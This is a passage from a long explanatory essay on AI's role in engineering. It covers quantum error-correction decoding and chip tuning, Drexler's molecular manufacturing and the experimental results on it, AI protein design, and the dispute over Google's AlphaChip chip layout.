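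The network used only 124 of those nanoseconds. Most of the rest went to collecting measurement signals and passing data between electronic units, which a better network would not speed up. The logical qubit failed in about 7% of rounds, almost the same as with matching done afterwards. That is a high error rate, but the experiment aimed to show that the feedback loop can finish in time. Yang and colleagues estimate that current FPGAs could handle this kind of decoder up to about distance 13.

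Other work suggests that useful decoders do not need enormous networks. Yan, Li and Du (2026), in *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction*, compared five designs, mostly in simulation and at distances up to 9. A simple network trained on ten million examples consistently beat more complex ones trained on datasets of the usual size, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for nearly the best accuracy. They had to store each number in the network in four bits to reach microsecond speeds on an FPGA. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (2026) describes a network that researchers can train on a single graphics chip. It beat matching on an IBM processor at distances 3 and 5 and came close to AlphaQubit on Google's data. It also beat matching on an operation that joins two logical qubits, which is a step towards decoding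 computations as well as memory.

### Tuning a chip by its own errors

A decoder deals with errors after they happen, while tuning the chip makes them rarer. Engineers normally tune a few settings at a time, with a separate measurement for each. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google instead adjusted more than a thousand settings together and used the error checks to judge the result.

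The researchers scored each group of settings by how often the checks changed, because the logical error rate is a poor signal to learn from. At one failure in ten billion cycles, a chip would run for nearly three hours, on average, before failing. In a real computation, nobody would know that it had failed, since the right answer is unknown. Checks change much more often, and the machine records the changes anyway.

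The program keeps a best guess for every setting and a range around it. In each round of learning, it draws a batch of slightly different combinations from these ranges, and the chip runs some cycles with each. The program then moves its best guess a little towards the combinations that produced fewer changed checks. Each setting affects only nearby checks (about 18 in the distance-5 code), so the program can ignore the others when evaluating that setting.

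In a simple model of the surface code, reducing the rate of changed checks by 1% reduces the logical error rate by (d + 1)/2 percent, where d is the distance. That is 3% at distance 5 and 4% at distance 7. Measurements on Willow agreed well with the model for small adjustments.

Experts first tuned the chip as well as they could with the usual methods. Reinforcement learning then cut the remaining logical errors by about 20%, consistently over five runs with each of two distance-5 codes. It also recovered good performance after the researchers randomly scrambled the settings. With AlphaQubit 2 as the decoder, a distance-7 surface code reached 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ errors per cycle, a record at the time.

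To test whether the program could keep up with a drifting chip, the researchers deliberately disturbed several settings, some suddenly and some in slow waves. The program lowered the average logical error rate by 24% compared with leaving the settings fixed, and made the rate 2.4 times as stable, measured by how widely it varied. When the program also adjusted the decoder, the improvements rose to 31% and 3.5 times. Adjusting the decoder required knowing how often the logical qubit failed, which would be difficult to determine during a real computation.

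These experiments repeated a short run many times, with a fresh quantum state each time. The researchers tested steering during one long computation only in simulation, with a distance-3 code. Steering is harder in that case because the program has to keep trying settings slightly worse than its best guess, which cause extra errors in the computation it is meant to protect. In the simulation, the benefit outweighed these extra errors as long as the drift was slow. Steering is far too slow to respond to bursts of errors from cosmic rays. The researchers also simulated a distance-15 code with almost 40,000 settings and found that learning took no more rounds than for a small code.

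The learning program is much simpler than the networks that control tokamaks. It uses an independent bell curve for each setting. The researchers say they chose this design because the chip supplies data too slowly to train a neural network. More computing power would not have made the chip supply data faster.

The largest reported gain from this kind of tuning is in preparing *magic states*, qubit states that a machine uses up to perform T gates. In *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025), Google's researchers prepared a state on Willow, checked it repeatedly and discarded it whenever a check found a problem. This reduced the error about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000, while keeping 8% of the attempts. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026), in *Bringing the magic*, announced the work's publication in *Science* in October. The researchers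 tuned the chip by reinforcement learning throughout. In its account of the tuning method, Google says this improved both the error and the share of attempts kept tenfold. Small improvements to each operation probably help a long procedure that discards every faulty attempt more than they help a memory.

Gains in simulation don't always carry over to real processors. Bagunu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction*, let a program choose when to run error checks on a three-qubit code. In simulation, checking once at the end gave 36 to 44% fewer logical errors than any fixed schedule tested. On IBM processors, a single late check worked better than no checks when the qubits were healthy, but not in two planned tests in which one qubit had degraded.

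### What a 20% improvement is worth

The usual scaling rule gives a way to compare these gains with better hardware. Suppose that the error rate at distance 7 is fixed at 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ and that each increase of two in distance divides it by Λ (lambda). At distance d the error rate is then

7.72 × 10⁻⁴ / Λ⁽ᵈ⁻⁷⁾ᐟ²

and one logical qubit needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. To reach 10⁻¹⁰, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 7.7 million. If Λ is 2, that takes 23 steps, which means distance 53 and 5,617 physical qubits for each logical one. If Λ is 5, it takes ten steps, or distance 27 and 1,457 qubits.

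Without the 20% gain from reinforcement learning, the starting error rate would have been 9.65 × 10⁻⁴, and the code would have needed one more step. This comparison slightly understates AI's contribution, because tuning also raises Λ by making physical errors rarer. By the same scaling rule, 20% fewer logical errors at distance 5 corresponds to about 7% fewer physical errors, which would raise Λ from 2 to about 2.15.

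| Case | Error rate at distance 7 | Λ | Distance needed for 10⁻¹⁰ | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tuning only | 9.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 55 | 6,049 |
| AI tuning, Λ unchanged | 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 53 | 5,617 |
| AI tuning, Λ slightly higher | 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.15 | 49 | 4,801 |
| Much better hardware | 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 27 | 1,457 |

On the more generous assumption, AI tuning saves about a fifth of the qubits, which is worthwhile for a machine that might otherwise need millions. Raising Λ from 2 to 5 saves about three quarters, but the physical error rate would have to fall by 60%. Errors at distance 7 would then fall too, so the real saving would be larger. Including that effect, the rule gives distance 23, the distance at which AlphaQubit 2 passed the target in simulation. If Λ stayed at 2, the error rate at distance 23 would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 40,000 times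 higher than in that simulation. The low error rate in the simulation therefore depends mostly on the assumed hardware.

Google's own progress divides similarly between AI and other improvements. R&D World gives the error rate of Willow's distance-7 code in the 2024 experiment as 0.143% per cycle. The later record of 0.0772% is lower by a factor of 1.85. Reinforcement learning accounts for a factor of about 1.25, which leaves about 1.5 for everything else. AlphaQubit 2 can have contributed little of that, since it was no more accurate than its predecessor on the 2024 data. Better devices and conventional tuning are the most likely explanation.

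Logical operations also depend heavily on hardware. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports simulations of larger versions of three basic logical gates that researchers had run at distance 3. Making the code larger brought no clear improvement at the chip's present error rates, but it clearly improved all three gates when there were half as many physical errors.

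### The newest processors

Google's record has since been beaten by a wide margin, mainly because of a different kind of hardware. Quantinuum's Helios uses charged barium atoms as qubits and moves them around so that any two can interact. In October 2026 Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reported a distance-7 colour code on Helios with about 5 × 10⁻⁶ errors per cycle, roughly 150 times lower than Willow's best. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, gives the same figure as 0.0005%. Each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by about 12. The error rate and the factor of 12 are both uncertain, because the distance-7 result rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each.

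| Processor | Code | Logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | Surface code, distance 7 | 1.43 × 10⁻³ |
| Willow, with AI tuning | Surface code, distance 7 | 7.72 × 10⁻⁴ |
| IBM Nighthawk r2, October 2026 | Surface code, distance 6 against one type of error and 3 against the other | 2.2 to 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Helios, October 2026 | Colour code, distance 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

One important improvement on Helios dealt with *leakage*, in which an atom slips into one of six energy levels that don't represent 0 or 1 and can then cause errors in every atom it interacts with. The researchers used laser pulses to push such atoms back while the machine was busy with other steps, so the pulses took no extra time. This reduced logical errors four-fold at distance 3 and eight-fold at distance 5, compared with a method that used only changes to the circuit.

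Lavasani and colleagues also tried two neural decoders, which cut the error rate by a factor of about 7 or 8 with each step in distance, compared with 12 for Tesseract. At distance 5, the neural decoders failed 37 and 29 times, while Tesseract failed 17 times. At distance 7, there were too few failures to tell the decoders apart. The neural decoders were at a disadvantage because they had trained only on simulated Helios data. But Frontier, a conventional decoder, was about as accurate as Tesseract and ran fast enough to keep up with the machine, so neural decoders have no clear advantage on this hardware yet.

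If Helios's improvement continued at the same rate, a logical qubit with 10⁻¹⁰ errors per cycle would need distance 17 and 433 physical qubits, many fewer than even the optimistic surface-code estimate. But a cycle on trapped ions takes a millisecond or more, so a computation that takes a week at one microsecond per cycle would take at least 19 years with the same number of cycles. Being able to connect any two qubits should reduce the number of cycles, but probably not a thousandfold.

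Helios has also done well with other codes. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports storing two logical qubits in 20 data qubits at distance 6, with about 5 × 10⁻⁵ errors per logical qubit per round. Discarding the least certain 0.4% of the runs lowered this to about 9 × 10⁻⁶, though the uncertainty is large.

The IBM result shows how much people can still gain by ordinary engineering. In *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, Kan, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) noticed that qubits on IBM's chip spent about 80% of each cycle waiting for measurements to finish. They shortened the measurement, combined it with the step that resets the measured qubits, and sent pulses to the waiting qubits to cancel some of the disturbance. These changes typically reduced logical errors by a factor of 3.8 or 1.4, depending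 on the type of information stored. They started from a less polished setup than Google's experts had, so the comparison with the 20% gain on Willow is only rough.

Kan and colleagues also ran the code for up to 150 rounds and found that the benefit of a larger distance weakened as errors built up. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a similar problem on Willow, where logical errors rose sharply in longer runs. The researchers traced the rise to data qubits heating up into a higher energy state. These errors are correlated in time, but they have an ordinary physical cause, unlike the correlations that Gil Kalai predicts. One proposed remedy is to reduce the heating. Another is to use the decoder's confidence after each cycle to decide whether to stop or wait for more checks.

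## Nanotechnology: designs on paper and results in the laboratory

Of the three technologies, atomically precise manufacturing looks on paper like the one that computation could help most. Its products would be solid objects made of common elements, without the turbulent plasma of fusion or the fragile quantum states of quantum computing. Eric Drexler also chose machines whose behavior is unusually easy to calculate. If those calculations are right, AI with enough computing power could design every gear, tool and chemical step of a factory before anyone built the first part, leaving only the construction.

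### Drexler's method

Drexler set out the physics in a 1991 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and in a book, *Nanosystems*, the next year. The book covers heat, errors and radiation damage, then bearings, gears and motors, and finally a complete factory and possible routes to it. The basic operation is *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine pushes a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules drift through a liquid and meet at random.

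Drexler wanted to design a machine that would work well enough, not the best possible one. A bridge engineer can show that a beam will hold twice the expected traffic even without knowing the exact load at which it will break. Drexler applied the same reasoning to stiff, diamond-like structures, using cautious estimates and wide margins.

Heat is the first worry, because it makes every atom jiggle. Treating a tool as a spring, the typical sideways error of its tip is

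σ = √(kT/s)

where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the tool's stiffness. (*Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the same formula in squared form.) At room temperature, 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the error is about 0.02 nanometres (nm), compared with about 0.15 nm for the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is off by half a bond length in one direction. With this tool, that happens about once in 4,000 attempts, which is far too often. A tool four times as stiff has half the typical error, and the reaction goes wrong less than once in a trillion attempts. The improvement is so large because big random displacements are much rarer than small ones.

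Margins help with the chemistry too. At room temperature, an unwanted reaction becomes ten times rarer for every 0.06 eV added to its energy barrier. If its barrier is 0.7 eV higher than that of the wanted reaction, it is about a trillion times rarer than the wanted one. To allow for errors of around 0.1 eV in the calculations, a cautious designer would accept only reactions for which the calculated difference between the barriers is at least 0.9 eV. Such margins are a good answer to the objection that quantum systems are too hard to calculate, as long as enough reactions have them.

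Drexler also described a much smaller machine that could build others. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), it would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Drexler expects mechanosynthesis to reach a million steps a second, which at one atom per step would place 20 million atoms in 20 seconds. If the machines could copy themselves, one machine would become a gram of machines after about 51 doublings.

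### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought all this was impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon such robots would arrive and answered "never". Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and three more letters followed. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange.

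Smalley's "fat fingers" objection is that a robot could not fit enough fingers into a space one nanometre across to control a chemical reaction. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms around it, so the robot would have to hold every one of them, using fingers that are themselves made of atoms.

Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. The atoms of a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, and these bonds hold them in place while the machine positions the whole molecule. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which uses a needle to image and move single atoms.

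The "sticky fingers" objection is that an atom will stick to the tool instead of staying where it is placed. This is a serious problem, but chemists can work on it. When the tool pulls back, the weakest bond tends to break, so the designer has to make the bond to the tool the weakest. Smalley gave no argument that this was impossible. In 2003, a few months before the final letters appeared, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan reported removing single silicon atoms from a surface and putting them back by mechanical contact alone.

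The debate then turned to enzymes. Drexler had written that proposed assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", need no such fingers. (A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins.) Smalley took this to mean that assemblers would contain enzymes, and asked how they could make anything that is unstable in water. He pointed out that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or titanium. Drexler replied that the factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. He had meant the comparison only to show that molecules can be guided precisely without a finger for every atom.

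Smalley overstated the limits of enzymes. Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water, and in 2016 Frances Arnold's group evolved a protein that bonds carbon to silicon. But these results left open the main question of whether a machine in a vacuum can do without the elaborate pocket that an enzyme wraps around its target.

Smalley made his best point in the last letter, where he agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction but said that it would usually be the wrong one. Drexler had advised choosing different conditions or a different product when that happened. Smalley replied that the combinations that work reliably might form "a very, very short list". Drexler could point to the great variety of products that chemists already make, but most of those reactions had never been tried with a mechanical tool,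 so he had little experimental evidence that the list was long. Smalley still had not shown that assemblers were impossible.

### The National Research Council's verdict

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that it could be used to make materials and simple devices, and also considered Drexler's proposals.

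The committee did not call such factories impossible. It accepted that the arguments use established science, but found few experiments on the key ideas. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the factories could use, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. It said that someone might readily build strong three-dimensional structures this way, but only with "tools that do not yet exist". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

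The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, and to studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation was right, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after his study, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### What is still unknown

The main open questions in nanotechnology don't involve unknown laws of physics. Finding *reaction pathways* is mostly a matter of computing the consequences of known laws. Chemists have to find a series of steps that builds the desired structure, and check that no other reaction is likely at each step. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools, made only of hydrogen, carbon and germanium, for building diamond. They worked through 65 reaction sequences and more than 300 possible side reactions, using about 100,000 hours of processor time. A large modern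 server could repeat the work in a few weeks. More computing power would allow more accurate methods and a wider search, but for years chemists have been able to calculate far more reactions than anyone has tested.

Designing *tool tips* is an engineering optimisation problem. A good tip has to hold its cargo firmly, release it at the right moment and be possible to manufacture. The atoms at the end of an ordinary microscope needle are often in an unknown arrangement, which can change without warning.

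Error rates are unmeasured, because measuring how often a step goes wrong requires repeating it many times on real surfaces, with their defects and stray molecules.

The hardest question is how to build the first machine. A working factory could make the parts for another, but nobody has built one. *Nanosystems* works backwards from the finished factory, through simpler, softer machines, to something chemists might make in a liquid. This is also an engineering problem, but there is no existing machine whose performance an AI could improve by trial and error.

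### AI at the needle

AI has made the probe microscope easier to operate. In 2020 Philipp Leinen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to pull flat organic molecules out of a single layer on silver. The microscope's needle attaches to one molecule and has to lift it along the right curved path, or the molecule slips off. The program had no image of the molecule during the lift and learned only from when the contact broke. It found paths that worked and removed molecules without human guidance.

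Two years later, I-Ju Chen and colleagues trained a program to drag single silver atoms across a silver surface. It set the voltage, current and needle path, and learned from attempts on the real microscope. It arranged 42 atoms in a regular pattern with the help of ordinary route-planning software.

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that automates more of the work. A neural network finds carbon monoxide molecules on copper, a program assigns each one to a target position, and reinforcement learning adjusts the voltage, current and speed during construction. The system also corrects for the microscope's slow drift. This automation greatly reduces human labour and allows larger patterns.

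These programs slide or lift things that are only loosely attached. The patterns they make survive only at very low temperatures, as the National Research Council noted about similar earlier experiments. The patterns are useful for studying how electrons behave, but this method could not make a gear. Work on chemical bonds is closer to what Drexler needs. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a deep-learning system that carried out reactions on its own and could select a single bond in a molecule with four bromine atoms.

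### The first structures built by mechanosynthesis

The best evidence for Drexler's side comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose papers list Freitas and Merkle as co-authors. The company reversed the usual microscope arrangement, replacing the single sharp needle above a flat surface with a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule serves as both a needle for taking images and a single-use tool. Chemists make the molecules in bulk, so every tool has the same structure, which largely solves the problem of not knowing a tip's structure.

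The main tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs. A germanium atom at the top holds two carbon atoms, capped by an iodine atom. To use the tool, the operator removes the iodine with a voltage, moves the chip until the target is exactly above the carbon, and switches the voltage off. The chip then repeatedly approaches and retreats, coming 0.05 nm closer each time, with an image taken after each attempt, until something changes.

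Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried this on bare silicon. Once the carbon touches the surface, it is bonded to both the tool's germanium and the surface's silicon. They calculated that breaking these bonds takes 5.21 and 5.18 eV respectively, which is too close to predict which will break. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it tore a silicon atom out of the surface, which is an example of the "sticky fingers" problem Smalley described.

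Blue and colleagues then shortened the legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of that bond to 5.49 eV. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team calls this perfect selectivity, though with 163 attempts the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%. They used the tool to remove about ten atoms in a row.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) changed the surface instead, so that they could add carbon reliably. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms wherever they wanted carbon to attach. They placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and added new pairs on earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms.

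| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake. The structures lasted for days or weeks at 4 kelvin.

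These results settle part of the debate in Drexler's favour. A mechanical tool can make and break strong bonds at chosen places, and it releases its carbon much more reliably when chemists prepare the surface first. Chemists can also redesign the tool so that it always removes silicon instead. Smalley was closer to right about the "short list". So far the company's reactions are mainly removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding pairs of carbon atoms, all on silicon and at very low temperatures. The advances came from chemistry and conventional quantum calculations, and AI played at most a small part.

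### How far this is from a factory

The process is slow. If each transfer places two carbon atoms and needs ten images that take three minutes each, the rate is four atoms an hour. That is not much faster than in 1989, when Don Eigler of IBM spent about 22 hours spelling the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, although forming strong carbon bonds is a much greater achievement. At four atoms an hour, Drexler's 20-million-atom machine would take about 570 years to build. Full automation at one atom per second would cut this to less than eight months.

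Errors would then be the main obstacle. At two atoms per step, the machine needs ten million steps. For an even chance of making no mistakes, the tool could fail only about once in 14 million steps, while the best-tested step in the table fails about once in 15 attempts. The requirement is less strict if the operator can repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues did this on a small scale when they used another tool to pick up a loose silicon atom left on the surface. But repairs take time, and each must be made before the next layer buries the mistake.

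AI could speed this up by recognising failed steps in images, choosing good tools and running many microscopes at once. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to classify the images. These improvements would be worthwhile, but the process would still require a room-sized microscope to build something too small to see.

### Proteins and DNA

In nanotechnology, AI has been most successful at designing proteins. Designers look for a chain of amino acids that folds into a useful shape. A popular neural network, RFdiffusion, starts from a random cloud of positions and gradually turns it into a plausible protein backbone. A second network generates an amino acid sequence for the backbone, and a third predicts whether that sequence will fold as intended. Researchers then order DNA that encodes the best candidates, use bacteria to make the proteins, and test them.

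Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target used to require testing thousands of candidates. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues reported that 19% of their RFdiffusion designs bound their targets, across five targets. For BindCraft, published in 2025, the success rate was 10 to 100%, depending on the target. Antibodies are harder to design, but the company Chai Discovery reported a hit rate of about 16% that year, with at least one hit for half of its 52 targets. A hit only has to bind measurably, so many hits would need more work before they could become medicines.

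Enzymes are harder still, because they have to hold their target precisely while it reacts. In 2023, Andy Hsien-Wei Yeh and colleagues tested 7,648 designs for an enzyme that produces light and found three that worked. In 2025, Anna Lauko and colleagues designed enzymes that split molecules called esters, using a cluster of amino acids found in nature. The measured structures matched the designs to within 0.1 nm, on average. Also in 2025, Dina Listov and colleagues designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a standard test reaction. They relied mainly on natural protein fragments and conventional calculations of atomic forces, which suggests that AI is not the only reason for recent progress.

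The usual measure is *catalytic efficiency*, which describes how fast an enzyme works when its target is scarce.

| Enzyme | Catalytic efficiency, per molar per second |
|---|---|
| Listov and colleagues, best initial design | 12,700 |
| Listov and colleagues, after changing one amino acid | More than 100,000 |
| Lauko and colleagues, best design | 220,000 |
| Typical natural enzyme | About 100,000 |
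| Fastest natural enzymes | 100 million to 1 billion |

The best designs are therefore about as efficient as an average natural enzyme, but they catalyze an easier reaction. Lauko's enzymes split an ester that chemists chose because it breaks easily. Natural digestive enzymes break the bonds that hold proteins together, which would otherwise last for centuries in water.

Designing DNA structures has required much less help from AI, because DNA's pairing rules are simple. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand from a virus into smiley faces and other shapes about 100 nm across by adding some 200 short strands that pinned it together. One drop of liquid contained billions of copies. Researchers have since made DNA hinges, boxes and motors. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps of 0.04 nm, though thermal motion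 made the actual distance fluctuate.

### Why proteins improved faster

Protein designers had a large head start in data. By the time deep learning arrived, biologists had spent half a century measuring the shapes of proteins and had put well over 100,000 of them in a single public database. Evolution had also produced many millions of related sequences, which contain clues about which parts of a protein touch each other. Probe microscopists have no comparable collection of data. The success rates for the four steps in Cowie and colleagues' table are based on 351 attempts, and results from one microscope may not apply to another with a different tip or surface.

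Protein designs are also cheap to test, and many can be tested at once. A company can print DNA for thousands of designs in one order, and cells then make the proteins with machinery that evolved billions of years ago. A biologist can test all of them in a few days, with vast numbers of copies of each. A researcher using a probe microscope usually tries one reaction at a time, in a vacuum and close to absolute zero. Automated laboratories could run more of these trials, but each would still take time on a scarce machine.

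Simulated data may make up for some of the shortage, since researchers can use physics to generate microscope images of molecules they have never measured. Simulation is less useful for learning how often a reaction fails, because the simulated surface has only the defects that researchers included. If a lack of data is holding probe chemistry back, larger models alone will not help much.

### Do proteins lead to Drexler's machines?

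Drexler thinks they do, and proposed protein engineering as a first step in 1981. In his plan, designed proteins and DNA would position small building blocks in a liquid to make products stiffer than proteins, and these would become parts of better machines. *Nanosystems* describes several such stages, from blocks that assemble by random motion to machines that work with diamond-like materials in a sealed space. The ribosome already builds products exact to the atom by following a program. AI has made the earliest stage far easier, which is the best reason to take the whole plan more seriously than in 2006.

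The British physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's designs, argues that biological machines work well because they are soft and use random thermal motion, which those designs try to suppress. If Jones is right, better proteins will lead to better medicines, sensors and catalysts, but engineers will have little reason to go on to build stiff machines that operate in a vacuum.

By a rough calculation, heat at room temperature moves the free end of a protein rod 3 nm square and 10 nm long by about 0.26 nm, more than the length of a carbon bond. This assumes the rod is fixed at the other end and has the stiffness of a typical protein, about 3 billion pascals. The end of a diamond rod of the same size moves by only 0.014 nm. Enzymes avoid the problem by surrounding their targets instead of reaching for them with an arm, but each new reaction usually needs a new pocket. A short, thick piece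 of protein is much stiffer than a rod, so early machines might manage with proteins if they move larger building blocks over short distances.

Proteins could therefore be the start of Drexler's route, but AI has so far improved only the first stage. Most designed proteins bind other molecules, speed up reactions in water or assemble into cages and fibres. The next stage would need a protein machine that adds pieces to a rigid structure at positions set by a program, and then repeats this with a different program.

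## AI chip layout in commercial use, and the dispute over it

Google has used AI to lay out parts of its commercial chips since 2020, so there is a record of everyday use as well as research results. Chip layout is a favorable case for the claim that computation can speed up engineering, because designers know the physical laws and can compare two layouts without building either, and software can calculate nearly everything that matters about a layout. Even so, researchers disagree about whether Google's method is better than older ones.

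### Arranging macros on a chip

Designers divide a large chip into sections and lay out each one separately. A section may contain hundreds of *macros* (large components such as memory arrays) and more than a million *standard cells* (tiny circuits that each do one simple operation). *Macro placement* means deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the cells into the remaining space and routes the wires.

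Long wires slow signals down and waste power, and if too many must cross the same area, they may not all fit. The physics is known, but layout is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the dispute use as a test, has 133 macros. There are about 10³⁸⁸ ways to give each macro its own square on a 30-by-30 grid, although macros would overlap in many of them.

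What matters in the end is the chip's speed, power use and area. To judge speed, designers give each signal a deadline and add up how late the late ones are. The industry calls this sum total negative slack, and "total lateness" will do here. Calculating it properly requires placing every cell and routing every wire, which is too slow for a program that tries many thousands of layouts. Such programs use a quick *proxy score* instead. One version of Google's is

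score = W + 0.5D + 0.5C

where W is the estimated wire length, D measures how densely the components are packed and C how congested the wiring is. Lower is better. To estimate the wire needed to join several components, the program draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width to its height. Components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need about 3 + 4 = 7 units of wire. Nothing in the score measures timing directly.

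### How AlphaChip works and where Google uses it

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published their method in *Nature* in 2021, and Google later named it AlphaChip. The program groups the standard cells into clusters and divides the chip section into a grid. A neural network places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. A second program then arranges the clusters as if the wires were springs pulling them together. The network gets its reward, the proxy score with the sign reversed, only after this step. This is the same kind of reinforcement learning that researchers have used to control plasmas. Google *pre-trained* the network on 20 other chip sections so that it could apply what it had learned to each new one.

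The *Nature* paper said that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The main results covered five sections of Google's TPUs. The paper also reported that AlphaChip beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, and that the margin over human experts grew each time. Google also used seven layouts in its Axion processors, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own designs. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the TPU layouts "superhuman". Marini (2025) reports in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that Google has since used the method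 for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* adds that AI helped design some of that chip's arithmetic circuits.

### The tests in San Diego

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's method in 2023 and found that it did worse than older methods. Google objected to how they had run its method, so they repeated and extended the tests. They report the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after peer review.

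They used three open designs with 133 to 324 macros, each in three chip technologies, making nine cases. They compared AlphaChip with human experts, simulated annealing, RePlAce and a commercial tool from the software company Cadence.

*Simulated annealing* starts with any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that improves the score. It also keeps some that worsen it, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in the score and T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from layouts that no single small change can improve. Cheng and colleagues started T at 0.005, so at first the program accepted 37% of changes that raised the score by 0.005. By the end it accepted almost none of them. They ran 80 copies of the program at once and regularly replaced the worse layouts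 with copies of the best eight.

The table gives the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in an older 45-nanometre technology.

| Method | Proxy score | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
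| Cadence's tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip, and its signals arrived much less late, with about one 8,000th of the computation. It had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Cadence's software also did the final routing for every method, which may have slightly favoured its own placement tool. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

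The comparison with simulated annealing is closer than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of the nine cases, annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven and had a better proxy score in six. But AlphaChip had less total lateness in five, according to the results table, though the text gives the number as six.

Timing results also vary a lot from run to run. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, and total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of those runs had identical settings, including the random seed, but their totals were 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. A single run of each method is therefore weak evidence of which is better at timing. The same problem affects the original paper's timing results on five TPU sections.

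### Google's four objections

Goldie and colleagues wrote their reply in 2024, so it concerns the first San Diego study. Their main objection, a fair one, was that the study used a network without pre-training, which removed the method's ability to learn from experience. On Ariane, they said, such a network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could do in six. For the second study, Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024. On three versions of Ariane, it took about as long to find a good layout as a network trained from scratch.

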